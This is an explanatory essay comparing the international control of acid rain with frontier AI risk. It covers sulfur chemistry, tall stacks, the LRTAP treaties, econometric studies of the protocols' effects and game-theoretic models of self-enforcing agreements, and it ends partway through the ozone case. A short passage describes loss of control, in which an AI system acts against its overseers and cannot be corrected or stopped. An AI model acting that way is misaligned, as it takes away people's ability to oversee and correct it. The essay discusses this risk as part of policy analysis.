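# Why acid rain controls succeeded, and whether AI risk shares the same conditions

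## What was acid rain, and what is being compared with it?

Acid rain is rain, snow, fog or dust that carries sulfuric or nitric acid, most of it from burning coal and oil. In the 1970s and 1980s it killed fish in Scandinavian and Canadian lakes and caused disputes between governments, because much of the pollution fell outside the country that emitted it. The review *A chronology of global air quality* reports that by 2016 European and North American emissions of sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, had fallen by about 90% from their peaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

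Artificial intelligence poses a similar problem. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. If one of those systems does serious damage, the victims may live anywhere. Damage that activity in one country causes in another is called transboundary harm. Acid rain is one of the few cases in which governments brought such harm largely under control, so it is an obvious place to look for methods. Its history is also easy to misremember, for instance by assuming that countries traded pollution permits with each other, which they did not.

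### How smoke became acid

Coal contains sulfur as an impurity. When the coal burns, the sulfur joins with oxygen to form sulfur dioxide, which picks up more oxygen in the air and then reacts with water. In outline:

S + O₂ → SO₂
2 SO₂ + O₂ → 2 SO₃
SO₃ + H₂O → H₂SO₄ (sulfuric acid)

Nitrogen oxides form in the same furnaces and in car engines, where heat makes nitrogen react with oxygen, and they later become nitric acid. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *What is Acid Rain?* attributes two thirds of the sulfur dioxide in the atmosphere and a quarter of the nitrogen oxides to power stations.

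The acids come down dissolved in rain and snow (wet deposition), or as gases and particles that settle on leaves, soil and buildings until the next rain washes them off (dry deposition). Ordinary rain is slightly acidic, with a pH of about 5.6, because carbon dioxide dissolves in it. Acid rain usually has a pH between 4.2 and 4.4. Each whole step on the pH scale is a tenfold change in acidity, so acid rain is roughly 16 to 25 times as acidic as ordinary rain.

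Soils and lakes can neutralize some of this acid. When there is more than they can neutralize, the acid water carries aluminum out of the soil and into streams, where it poisons fish. *The end of acid rain* (Works in Progress, 2023) says the same natural buffering made recovery possible once emissions fell. Recovery is slow, however, and in *Acid rain and air pollution* (2019), Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues expect the effects of past emissions to last for decades.

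### Tall stacks

Some of the long-distance pollution was a side effect of an earlier clean-up. In 1952 a smog in London killed about 12,000 people, and in 1956 Parliament passed the Clean Air Act. Over the next three decades many urban power stations closed, and much larger ones opened in the countryside, each burning around 5 million tonnes of coal a year. Many had chimneys 200 meters high, which released smoke into faster winds, so it thinned out before it reached the ground nearby.

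This worked locally. *A chronology of global air quality* reports that London's smoke and sulfur dioxide fell 60% between 1962 and 1975. But none of the big new British power stations had equipment to remove sulfur until Drax, in Yorkshire, in 1988, so the sulfur went elsewhere.

Federal air standards in the early 1970s gave American utilities a direct reason to build tall smokestacks. The standards limited pollutant concentrations at ground level, and a tall stack helped a plant meet them without removing anything from its smoke. The country had 2 stacks above 500 feet (about 150 meters) in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985, according to *Air Quality* (2011), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Congress had tried to weaken the incentive in 1977 by barring states from giving plants credit for excess height. The most famous tall stack was in Canada. *Lessons Learned from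 the Acid Rain Battles* (Gunn, Yan and Smol, 2021) describes the nickel company Inco's 381-meter "Super Stack" in Sudbury, Ontario, then the world's tallest, which dispersed emissions over the border into the United States.

Sulfur oxides stay in the air for a few days, long enough to cross national borders. A typical wind at the relevant height blows at 10 meters per second, or 864 kilometers a day, so in two days it could carry them farther than the distance from London to Stockholm. The experts GAO consulted could not separate the effect of stack height on how far the sulfur traveled from the effects of weather, the heat of the smoke and the amount of it. In the early 1950s, before most of the tall stacks existed, a British researcher calculated that most of Britain's sulfur was already blowing out past the coast.

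### From the first evidence to the treaties

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published a newspaper article called "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations of Europe". Rain and lakes had become much more acidic over the previous decade, and Odén linked the change to Europe's growing sulfur emissions. Much of the data came from sampling stations that Hans Egnér had founded to learn how much the air was fertilizing crops.

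Sweden took the matter to the OECD, the organization of industrial democracies, within weeks. Grennfelt and colleagues recount that delegates on its air pollution committee thought sulfur dioxide was a local problem that tall stacks would easily solve. The Swedish delegate, close to losing the argument, pointed out that radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests had traveled between continents. The committee then agreed to look into Sweden's concern.

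Swedish scientists prepared a case study for the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm, with a first estimate of how much of the sulfur falling on Sweden came from abroad. They projected that half the country's lakes and rivers would reach a critical pH within 50 years if emissions kept growing as they had. The conference adopted the principle that states should not damage the environment beyond their borders. In 1977, a later OECD project with 11 countries confirmed that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air of every country in Europe.

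About thirty countries, including the United States, Canada and states on both sides of the Cold War divide, signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution (the LRTAP Convention) in November 1979. It took effect in 1983. The polluting states had refused targets, and Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, calls the result a "loose" framework, with no numerical limits or timetable. It did include EMEP, a shared program for monitoring pollution and modelling how it travels between countries.

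Numerical targets came later, in protocols that countries could choose whether to join. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required its parties to cut sulfur emissions, or the flow of sulfur across their borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993 (text on the treaty portal InforMEA). Britain, Poland, Spain and the United States did not join. The 1994 Oslo Protocol replaced the flat percentage with a separate ceiling for each country. Negotiators started from critical loads, the most acid deposition an ecosystem can take without known long-term damage.

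Between those two protocols, the United States passed the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments. Title IV aimed to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. Under it, power plants received allowances that they could buy and sell, each permitting one ton of emissions. In March 1991 the United States and Canada signed an agreement on acid rain. By 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-United States Air Quality Agreement*, sulfur dioxide emissions had fallen 78% in Canada and 92% in the United States from 1990 levels. Scholars dispute how much of the decline on either continent the treaties caused.

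The trading took place inside one country. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* describes a cap on power plants in the contiguous United States, under one law and one regulator. Treaties covered cross-border pollution, and in them each government promised a national result and could largely choose how to achieve it. The nearest thing to international trading is a clause in the Oslo Protocol, formally the *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994). It allowed the parties to decide whether two or more of them could meet their obligations jointly, under rules still to be written. Anyone proposing an international permit system for AI can therefore cite acid rain as a precedent for permit trading, but not for trading between countries.

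### Ozone and climate

The second success was in controlling ozone depletion. Ozone high in the atmosphere shields life from short-wave ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy that ozone. Governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. CFCs damage the ozone layer everyone shares, no matter where they are released, whereas sulfur harms downwind neighbors. The ozone layer is recovering, but unevenly. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The US agency that measures it, NOAA (2026), blamed the weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track.

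Climate change is the contrasting case. Carbon dioxide comes out of many of the same chimneys, many of the same governments have negotiated over it, and scientists have studied it at least as thoroughly, yet global emissions remain far above their 1990 level. According to Works in Progress, a 30% cut within about a decade, which many European countries accepted for sulfur, would never have made it into an early climate agreement. Carbon is harder to cut partly because it is the fuel itself, whereas sulfur is an impurity that a scrubber can strip from the smoke while the plant goes on burning coal. The damage is also spread differently. Sulfur pollution hurt the countries that emitted it as well as their neighbors, but warming does not fall equally on the countries that cause it. Climate is therefore a useful check on explanations of the acid rain success, because an explanation based only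 on good science and a framework convention would have predicted success on climate too.

### Externalities, abatement and free-riding

Suppose two neighboring countries each run a coal plant, and each ton of sulfur dioxide does $200 of damage at home and $400 across the border (the figures are invented). The $400 is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. From the plant owner's point of view, the $200 is also an externality, but a national government can deal with that by itself.

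Abatement is any action that reduces a harmful emission or risk. Here it means fitting a scrubber, at an abatement cost of, say, $300 a ton. If both countries abate, each avoids $600 of damage for $300 and comes out $300 ahead. But a country does better if only its neighbor abates, because it then avoids $400 of damage for nothing. Benefiting from others' restraint without sharing its cost is called free-riding. The neighbor, meanwhile, has spent $300 to save itself $200, so it would do better to stop. Both countries therefore end up polluting, although each would be better off if both abated.

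The outcome depends heavily on the numbers. If each ton emitted did $350 of damage at home, or if a scrubber cost $150, each country would clean up without a treaty.

### Three kinds of AI risk

"AI risk" lumps together problems that work in different ways, and the comparison with sulfur has to treat them separately.

Misuse is when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example through a cyberattack, fraud or, in the worst case, a biological weapon. It crosses borders because the developer, the user and the victim can be in three different countries, and because anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it far from where its developers trained it. Unlike smoke, which needs only wind to spread, misuse depends on someone wanting to do damage, so the amount of AI a country produces is a poor guide to the harm it exports.

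Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. A system with internet access can affect computers in other countries directly, and in the extreme scenarios the harm is global wherever the system started. In its geographic reach, the problem looks more like ozone depletion than sulfur pollution. But unlike sulfur, which fell every day and which scientists could collect, the worst forms of loss of control are possible future events, and experts disagree about how likely they are.

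The remaining risk comes from competition between developers, or between the governments behind them. A company that fears a rival may shorten its safety tests or release a system early, and a government may excuse it for the same reason. This pressure crosses borders. When one country rushes, others think they have less time for caution, which raises the chance of both misuse and loss of control everywhere. Sulfur pollution had no real equivalent, since one country's smoke did not lead its neighbors to burn more coal.

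### Five conditions

Explanations of why governments managed to control sulfur and CFCs draw on five conditions, and the case for borrowing from them depends on which of the five AI shares:

- Incentives: governments had reasons of their own to cut pollution, beyond concern for their neighbors.
- Measurement: inspectors could count emissions, and models could trace them from one country to another.
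- Cheap abatement: the technology existed, at a price well below the damage it prevented.
- Scientific assessment: experts whom the different sides trusted established the harm and helped governments turn it into limits.
- Trading design: the American permits had a clear unit, a fixed total and a penalty for anyone who exceeded their share.

These depend on one another. An allowance to emit one ton only works if someone measures emissions, so the American law also required plants to install continuous monitors, according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*. But not all five were necessary everywhere. European governments cut sulfur emissions mostly by setting limits for power plants, with no international permit market.

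## Did international treaties cause the fall in pollution?

Treaties probably caused some of the fall in pollution, but economists disagree about how much. For sulfur, their estimates range from no effect to almost half of the reduction that a group of treaty members had achieved by 1993.

Pollution clearly fell. Besides the drop of about 90% in sulfur dioxide, Europe and the United States have cut nitrogen oxides by more than 60% since 1980, according to *A probe into the acid deposition mitigation path in China*. *Is Moss Still a Reliable Biomonitor of Nitrogen and Sulfur Deposition* reports that Europe's sulfur emissions have dropped by more than 80% since 2000 alone. But nobody can observe how far emissions would have dropped without the treaties.

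### Why signing and cutting go together

Most of the research concerns the Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30% cut in sulfur emissions by 1993. The countries that ratified it did reduce their emissions. But ratifying was voluntary, and governments that had already made most of the cut could promise it most easily. France, for example, would have burned less coal and oil even without signing, because it opened nuclear power stations throughout the 1980s under a program launched in 1974 after the oil crisis.

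Slechten and Verardi (2016), in *Measuring the impact of multiple air-pollution agreements on global CO2 emissions*, note that a treaty's effect is hard to estimate because a country's emissions may influence whether it ratifies, and because it is hard to say when a treaty starts to work. Both problems matter a great deal when estimating the effect of the Helsinki Protocol.

Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, call an agreement successful only if its signatories cut emissions more than they would have without it. To estimate this, they compared the change in signatories' emissions with the change in non-signatories' emissions. In an invented example, signatories' emissions fall from 100 to 60 over ten years, while those of similar countries outside the treaty fall from 100 to 75. The treaty's estimated effect is the signatories'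 extra reduction of 15 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups' emissions would have changed by the same amount without the treaty.

Bratberg and colleagues studied the Sofia Protocol of 1988, which required members to return their nitrogen oxide emissions to the 1987 level by 1994. Using data on 25 European countries, they found that members cut emissions by about 2.4% a year more than they would have without the treaty.

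### The studies that found no effect on sulfur

The evidence on sulfur is less encouraging. *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova 2005) examined the 1985 Helsinki Protocol using data from 19 European countries between 1980 and 1994. The countries that ratified the protocol cut their emissions significantly, but after accounting for the fact that countries chose whether to join, the study found that the protocol itself had no discernible effect on emissions.

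The economists Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta used a much longer record, covering 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002, in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (2007). In a simple comparison that allowed for income and population, Helsinki members' emissions fell about 6% a year faster than other countries' did. But emissions trends had already differed between countries before the treaty, and when Aakvik and Tjøtta let each country have its own long-run growth rate, the effect halved to 3.1% a year. To see how often chance alone would produce a figure like that, they assigned 1,000 imaginary protocols to countries at random. The real effect was either highly significant or not significant at all, depending on how they did the random assignment. They gave a conditional "yes" to the question of whether such agreements work.

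Aakvik and Tjøtta withdrew that finding four years later. Their 2011 paper, *Do collective actions clear common air?*, let each country's emissions follow their own curve instead of a straight line, and found no significant effect of either the Helsinki Protocol or its successor, the 1994 Oslo Protocol.

Fitting a separate curve to each country's emissions avoids attributing to a treaty a decline that was already under way, but it can also hide a decline that the treaty caused. If a country's emissions are level until 1980 and then fall steadily because of a treaty, a curve fitted to the whole period bends down with them. Since the method counts only departures from the curve, it finds very little effect. The null result of 2011 could therefore mean that Helsinki had no effect, or that the curves absorbed its effect.

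### Synthetic control

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, dealt with the different starting paths in another way. The method, synthetic control, creates an artificial twin for each treaty member by mixing countries that stayed out. For Helsinki it went like this:

1. Choose the members to study. Isaksen used twelve: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Germany and the former communist countries were too disrupted by the end of the Cold War to include.
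2. Collect possible ingredients for the twins, known as donors. There were 51, all countries that had not ratified, among them the United States, Britain, Japan and New Zealand. Isaksen dropped the poorest fifth of countries, those with long wars and those with very erratic emissions.
3. Put everyone on the same scale, by setting each country's emissions per person to 100 in the year before the treaty's assumed start.
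4. Find the mixture of donors that most resembled the member before that date.
5. Keep the mixture fixed and follow it forward. The gap that opens between the member and its twin is the estimated effect.
6. Repeat the exercise for each donor, as if it had joined. These placebo runs show how large a gap appears when there is no treaty to cause one.

In step 4, a computer picks the donor weights *w* that make this sum as small as possible:

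Σₘ vₘ (Xₘ − Σⱼ wⱼ Xⱼₘ)²

Here Xₘ is the member's value on characteristic *m*, Xⱼₘ is donor *j*'s value on it, and vₘ is its importance. The donor weights add up to one. Isaksen gave 50% of the importance to the past path of emissions, 40% to their level, and most of the rest to income per head.

The twin is fitted only to the years before the treaty, so nothing that happens afterwards can affect the fit. The method needs a long run of earlier data from many countries, but the official European figures go back only to 1980, so Isaksen used a global database that starts in 1970. Its compilers calculated emissions from each country's recorded activity, such as fuel use, and from assumptions about the technology in use.

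Isaksen found an effect for all three protocols studied. The third, the Geneva Protocol of 1991, covers volatile organic compounds, which are vapors from fuels, paints and solvents that help form smog. The gaps in the table are percentages of the emissions level just before the start year.

| Protocol | Start year | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years | Members' actual change by the deadline | Twins' change |
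|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki (sulfur dioxide) | 1980 | 23% lower | 22% lower | −49% (1993) | −27% |
| Sofia (nitrogen oxides) | 1987 | 11% lower | 18% lower | 0% (1994) | +20% |
| Geneva (volatile organic compounds) | 1990 | 15% lower | 20% lower | −37.5% (1999) | −20.5% |

On these figures, members had cut sulfur emissions by 49% by 1993, and about 22 percentage points of that were due to the agreement. They would have cut the other 27 points anyway, which is nearly the 30% that the protocol required. The target was therefore close to what these countries would have done without the agreement, as some theorists say treaty targets usually are, but they cut far more than it required.

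The effect varied widely between countries. The Netherlands' emissions were 47 points below its twin's over the period, while Canada's were slightly above its twin's. Leaving out the Netherlands would lower the average effect for 1980 to 1994 from 18 points to about 16. No single country's result is statistically significant. France had one of the larger gaps, but four placebo runs produced bigger ones. The combined result for all twelve countries is significant at the 1% level, but only at the 10% level when Isaksen allows for neighboring countries tending to move together.

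Across ten alternative versions of Isaksen's analysis, the average sulfur effect ranged from 17 to 28 points. The United States was one of the most heavily used donor countries, and its emissions were falling for reasons unrelated to the treaties, including railroad deregulation, which made low-sulfur coal cheaper to ship. Removing the United States and New Zealand changed the estimate only slightly, to 20 points.

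The results for the other two protocols are easier to doubt, because the European Community was regulating the same pollutants at the same time. It limited emissions from large power plants in 1988, the year of the Sofia Protocol, and required catalytic converters in new cars from 1993. Isaksen regards these laws as one way the protocol worked, but concedes that European governments might have passed them without it. The Geneva estimate also depends heavily on Japan, which makes up more than half of the twin for ten of the twelve members. Without Japan and Ireland, the average effect falls from about 13 points to 9. The journal version, Isaksen (2020), has the same title and conclusion, that all three protocols reduced emissions well below what they would otherwise have been.

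### When did the Helsinki Protocol start to work?

The sulfur result depends on measuring the effect from 1980. When Isaksen measured it from 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, the effect was small and statistically insignificant.

The year-by-year estimates show why. Members were 2 points below their twins in 1980, 13 points below in 1981 and 23 points below in 1984. The gap then fluctuated without growing much, and was again 23 points in 1994. The protocol opened for signature in July 1985, so the whole gap appeared before any country could sign. With a 1987 start, each twin has to match a history that includes those early cuts. It is therefore built from donors whose emissions had also been falling, and from 1987 members and twins decline at much the same pace.

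Isaksen argues for 1980 on the grounds that governments act before a treaty becomes law. They had signed the LRTAP Convention in November 1979, mainly because of sulfur. The protocol later measured cuts from 1980, so any government that expected this had a reason to start early. If this is right, the whole negotiating process that began in 1979 accounts for the 22 points, and the legal duty to cut by 30% added little.

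A serious objection is that Isaksen chose the twelve members because they later ratified Helsinki, and a country that had already made deep cuts by 1985 had good reason to ratify. Matching countries on their 1970s emissions doesn't correct for this, because the selection depended on what happened in the early 1980s. Isaksen mentions this possibility in a footnote and answers that 1979 is the natural starting point for judging the framework as a whole. But Britain and the United States also belonged to the framework, and this comparison includes them in the donor pool. When Isaksen removed all such countries from the pool, the average effect rose to 28 points, which suggests that the Convention may have influenced them as well. Removing them doesn't solve the selection problem, however, because the treated group still consisted of countries that chose to ratify.

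Starting in 1987 has the opposite fault. It means assuming that no government acted on a treaty it was negotiating or had signed until the treaty took legal effect, which is hard to believe because utilities need years to plan and build equipment. The legal obligation alone probably did little. The diplomacy around it may have done much more, up to about 22 points, but an unknown part of that is selection.

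The disagreement with Aakvik and Tjøtta arises from much the same choices. Isaksen applied their kind of analysis to the global data and found a clear effect with a 1980 start date, a smaller one with a 1985 start date, and almost none after adding a separate trend for each country. Changing the comparison countries made little difference.

None of these estimates covers all of Europe's decline. Isaksen's stop in 1994 and leave out Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were among the dirtiest places on the continent. They also give Luxembourg as much weight as Italy, so multiplying 22 points by Europe's total emissions would not give the tonnage that the treaty saved.

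### How much do other treaties tell us?

Most treaties do not seem to work, according to a 2022 review by the health-law scholar Steven Hoffman and colleagues. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by Hoffman and his co-author Mathieu Poirier, summarizes the review. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

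Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects that governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security did not, at least not measurably. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expelling a member, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

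The Sofia Protocol had no sanctions, as Bratberg and colleagues point out, and required members in a dispute to negotiate. The LRTAP Convention mostly offered monitoring and reporting, which are similar to the oversight and transparency that did not seem to help. This seems to weaken the case that the acid rain protocols reduced pollution.

But an average over 53 treaties is weak evidence about any one of them. To combine studies of subjects as different as child labor and sulfur, the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty (the standard error). A Z-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 counts as significant. It measures how confident a researcher can be that an effect is not zero, so a large effect can still have a low Z-statistic when there are few countries to study. For example, Aakvik and Tjøtta's 2007 estimate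 for Helsinki was a cut of 3.1% a year, which would leave emissions about 22% lower after the eight years from 1986 to 1993. But the standard error was 2.1 percentage points, so the Z-statistic is only about 1.5 and the effect counts as insignificant.

Pooling also preserves the flaws of the original studies. If country-specific curves hid the effect of Helsinki, the average hides it too. The team anticipated some of this in its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which provided for separate analyses by policy area, type of enforcement and study design because weaker or stronger methods might give different answers.

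The enforcement result has the same selection problem as the other results in this field. A government that intends to comply has little to fear from penalties, so treaties with penalties may attract the governments most likely to keep them. When signing has no downside, treaties can instead attract governments that are unlikely to comply. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, which would make those treaties look harmful.

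One of the review's findings does fit the acid rain record. Researchers found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may change what governments do, which is close to Isaksen's argument for 1980. The same pattern would appear if governments tend to sign treaties after they have already started to act.

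Direct studies of the sulfur treaties deserve more weight than the average across treaties. The average is more useful for a treaty that does not exist yet, such as one on frontier AI, because there are no direct studies of it. The average gives a reason to expect little from a promise without penalties, but not to assume that penalties would be enough.

### Cleaner air and damaged soil

Whether or not treaties caused the fall in emissions, the damage from acid rain takes longer to repair. Decades of acid rain washed away much of the calcium and magnesium that soil needs to neutralize acid, and weathering rock replaces them slowly. Lakes are also slow to recover, since much of their water drains through the same soil.

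The Ore Mountains, on the border between Germany and the Czech Republic, had some of Europe's worst damage, with forest dying back on more than 40,000 hectares in the 1970s and 1980s. *Long-Term Monitored Norway Spruce Plots in the Ore Mountains* reports that sulfur dioxide in the air then fell tenfold between 1989 and 1999, as large polluters removed sulfur from their smoke and local industry shrank. But the soil had already taken in a large amount of sulfur. Around 1980, more than 200 kilograms per hectare reached the ground each year under mature spruce, because trees catch pollution that would blow past open land. Deposition dropped where the trees died and foresters felled them, but the stands that survived may have continued to acidify their own soil.

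Mountain forests have recovered more slowly than scientists expected, according to *Factors controlling Mn and Zn contents in leaves*, partly because nitrogen oxides have not fallen as far as sulfur. Europe's emissions of ammonia, which comes mainly from farming and can also acidify soil, fell only 12% between 2000 and 2020. Nitrogen is still making the soil more acidic in some European forests. *Further reduction in soil bacterial diversity under severe acidification* reports that soil bacteria are still being lost there, even where the pH was already below 4.5.

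The treaty's members reached a similar conclusion when they reviewed the Gothenburg Protocol, the 1999 agreement that covers sulfur, nitrogen and other pollutants together. They found that emissions had fallen but that long-term damage to health, crops and ecosystems would continue, as DevelopmentAid reported. They decided in 2023 to revise the protocol and were still discussing the terms in 2025, according to Pollution Online's *To Further Tackle Air Pollution, Progress Continues On Gothenburg Protocol Revision* (2025).

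## Why did countries agree to cut pollution that fell on others?

Most governments that cut sulfur or CFCs expected their own countries to benefit. To draw in countries that did not expect to benefit, the members of the ozone treaty offered money for joining and refused to trade in CFCs with anyone who stayed out. The sulfur treaties had no such payments or penalties, and Britain, which sent much of its pollution abroad, did not join the first one.

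### A two-country example

Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 4, and that each cut is worth 3 to the country that makes it and 3 to its neighbor. If both cut, each pays 4 and receives 6, a gain of 2. But each country is better off by 1 if it doesn't cut, whatever its neighbor does, so neither cuts. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a cut is worth 5 at home, perhaps because foresters discover that the smoke is killing the country's own trees. It is still worth 3 to the neighbor. A country that cuts alone now gains 1, so both cut, with or without a treaty.

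The last version returns the benefit at home to 3 and adds a treaty. Its members cut their pollution and restrict trade with any country outside, which costs the outsider 2. For simplicity, the restriction costs the members nothing. If the neighbor has joined, a country gets 2 by joining and 1 by staying out. If the neighbor has not joined, a country that joins cuts alone and loses 1. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this a coordination game.

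| | Benefit at home 3 | Benefit at home 5 | Benefit at home 3, outsiders lose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut | 2 each | 4 each | 2 each |
| Only A cuts | A −1, B 3 | A 1, B 3 | A −1, B 1 |
| Neither cuts | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

Coordination is easier than voluntary sacrifice because no country gains by continuing to pollute while the other cuts. With these numbers, a country only has to think its neighbor is more likely than not to join. A treaty can remove the risk of cutting alone with a minimum participation rule, under which it takes effect only when enough countries have ratified. If the minimum here is two, a country that ratifies alone has no duty to cut and loses nothing.

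Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe how the treaty on oil pollution at sea set a technical standard for tankers. Coastal states had their own reasons to keep substandard ships out of their ports, so as more states adopted the standard, tankers that did not meet it became less useful.

### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

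No court or police force can make a country join a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it. The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) considers the case above, where a cut costs 4 and is worth 3 to each country. With only two countries, both sign and cut, even without a trade penalty. Each knows that if it left, the other would stop cutting too, so its own gain would fall from 2 to 0.

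If all five countries cut pollution, each would gain 11 (5 × 3 − 4). But only two sign the treaty, and they gain 2 each while the three outsiders gain 6 each. An outsider that joined would gain only 5 (3 × 3 − 4), so the outsiders stay out. The two members stay in because the treaty would collapse if either left. Together the five countries gain 22, compared with 55 if all of them cut.

If the five agreed that everyone would stop cutting once anyone left, nobody would believe the threat, because the remaining four would still get 8 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. A milder punishment has the same weakness. Suppose that when a cheater goes back to cutting, the others suspend their own cuts for a while. With two countries, the punisher gains from this, because it gets 3 from the other's cut while making none itself, instead of the 2 it gets when both cut. With five, each punisher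 gets 3 instead of 11, so they would all rather forgive the cheater, and a country that expects forgiveness has little reason not to cheat.

The general formula is short. If *z* countries cut, let each of them receive

−*c* + *dz*

and each country that does not cut receive *bz*. Here *c* is the cost of cutting, and *d* and *b* are what one country's cut is worth to a country that cuts and to one that doesn't (both 3 in the example). The number of signatories is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. With a cost of 4 and a benefit of 3, that is two.

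Large treaties are possible under this rule, but only when they achieve little. If a cut costs a country 149 and is worth 1 to every country, a treaty can keep 150 members, and each gains only 1. At the earlier cost of 4 and benefit of 3, 150 countries could gain 446 each if they all made the cut, but only two would sign. When cooperation is worth more, members lose more by carrying out a threat to stop cutting, so the threat is less believable.

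*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) surveys the later theory, in which a common version of the model gives at most three members. It also shows that an agreement can attract more countries by asking less of each. Full membership is therefore poor evidence that a treaty has overcome free-riding. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) points out that countries can all sign and still free-ride by agreeing to do too little.

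Harstad's model, however, produces larger groups by letting members choose how long the agreement lasts. Short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, since a country that has already invested can expect tougher demands at the next round. A group with few members may still choose a short agreement in the hope that others will join later. The prospect of a short agreement makes staying out less attractive, so more countries join at the start. Barrett's 1998 model also treats all countries as identical, which is a poor description of Europe's sulfur emitters.

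Lawyers and political scientists have argued about whether treaties need penalties. Abram and Antonia Chayes thought that governments mostly keep their promises because international law requires it. George Downs and two colleagues replied that governments mostly make promises that are easy to keep. Barrett tested the first view by assuming that every signatory complies, and still only two of the five countries joined the treaty. So the harder problem is getting countries to join a demanding treaty.

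### Acid rain

Sulfur was partly a domestic problem, so many governments were closer to the second version of the example than to the first. Aakvik and Tjøtta note that for many European countries most of the sulfur and nitrogen oxides came from abroad. But these countries' own power stations also harmed their people and forests, which gave governments a reason to care about emissions even without a treaty.

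West Germany changed its position on pollution controls because of damage at home. *Reversing Course* (Sprinz and Wahl 1998) calls the country a "dragger" in the 1970s, when its officials doubted that anyone could link particular emissions to particular damage. In the early 1980s, German surveys documented widespread forest decline, which the public knew as *Waldsterben* (forest death). The government imposed strict limits at home, then pressed for similar rules in the European Community and among the members of the LRTAP Convention. According to Sprinz and Wahl, the damage first had to become an issue in domestic politics, and foreign policy then served mainly to get other countries to follow.

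Britain, the other big sulfur emitter in Western Europe, took the opposite position. Its officials did not believe that acidification was a serious problem in Britain, according to the law article *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983). Its neighbors downwind saw more of the damage. A newspaper report from April 1982, *Ten billion dying trees*, put the sulfur falling on Norway at about 250,000 tons a year, of which 60,000 came from Britain. It also reported that the British environment secretary, Michael Heseltine, had refused to attend a ministerial conference on acid rain in Stockholm that June.

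In August 1982 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government accepted that British sulfur was partly responsible for damage to Central European forests and Scandinavian lakes. The government replied that the forest damage was probably due to local pollution and that Britain's contribution was "certainly a minor factor" (Hansard, 1982). The claim about the forests had some basis, since Central Europe had many polluting power stations of its own. But the reply was also convenient for Britain, which would have paid for the scrubbers while Norway got much of the benefit.

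The countries that wanted cuts went ahead without Britain. In 1984 Canada and nine European countries met in Ottawa and promised to cut sulfur dioxide by at least 30% before 1993. Time's *A treaty to curb acid rain* reported that people quickly named them the "30% club" and that they hoped to put pressure on other countries. The next year, the Helsinki Protocol made a 30% cut a treaty obligation.

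It also helped that the negotiating countries were neighbors. Barrett argued in 2000 that regional problems are easier to solve because fewer countries are involved and because they deal with each other often, so how they treat each other in one negotiation can affect another. Aakvik and Tjøtta mention European integration, NATO and trade as settings where governments met repeatedly. These repeated dealings may help explain why Greece, Ireland, Poland and Britain signed the Oslo Protocol in 1994 after not signing the Helsinki Protocol, but Oslo's separate ceiling for each country may have mattered more.

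The Helsinki Protocol eventually had 22 parties, far more than the two or three that the simplest models predict. This could still fit Barrett's theory if most members wanted to cut emissions for their own benefit, or if the treaty required little beyond what they would have done anyway. Germany's history supports the first explanation. Isaksen's estimate that members would have cut emissions by 27% without any agreement supports both.

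### Ozone

The United States had good reason to cut CFCs even if nobody else did. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reproduces the EPA's estimates of what the Montreal Protocol would cost and bring the country, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | US cuts alone | All countries cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the US | 21 | 21 |
| Benefit to the US | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Net gain to the US | 1,352 | 3,554 |

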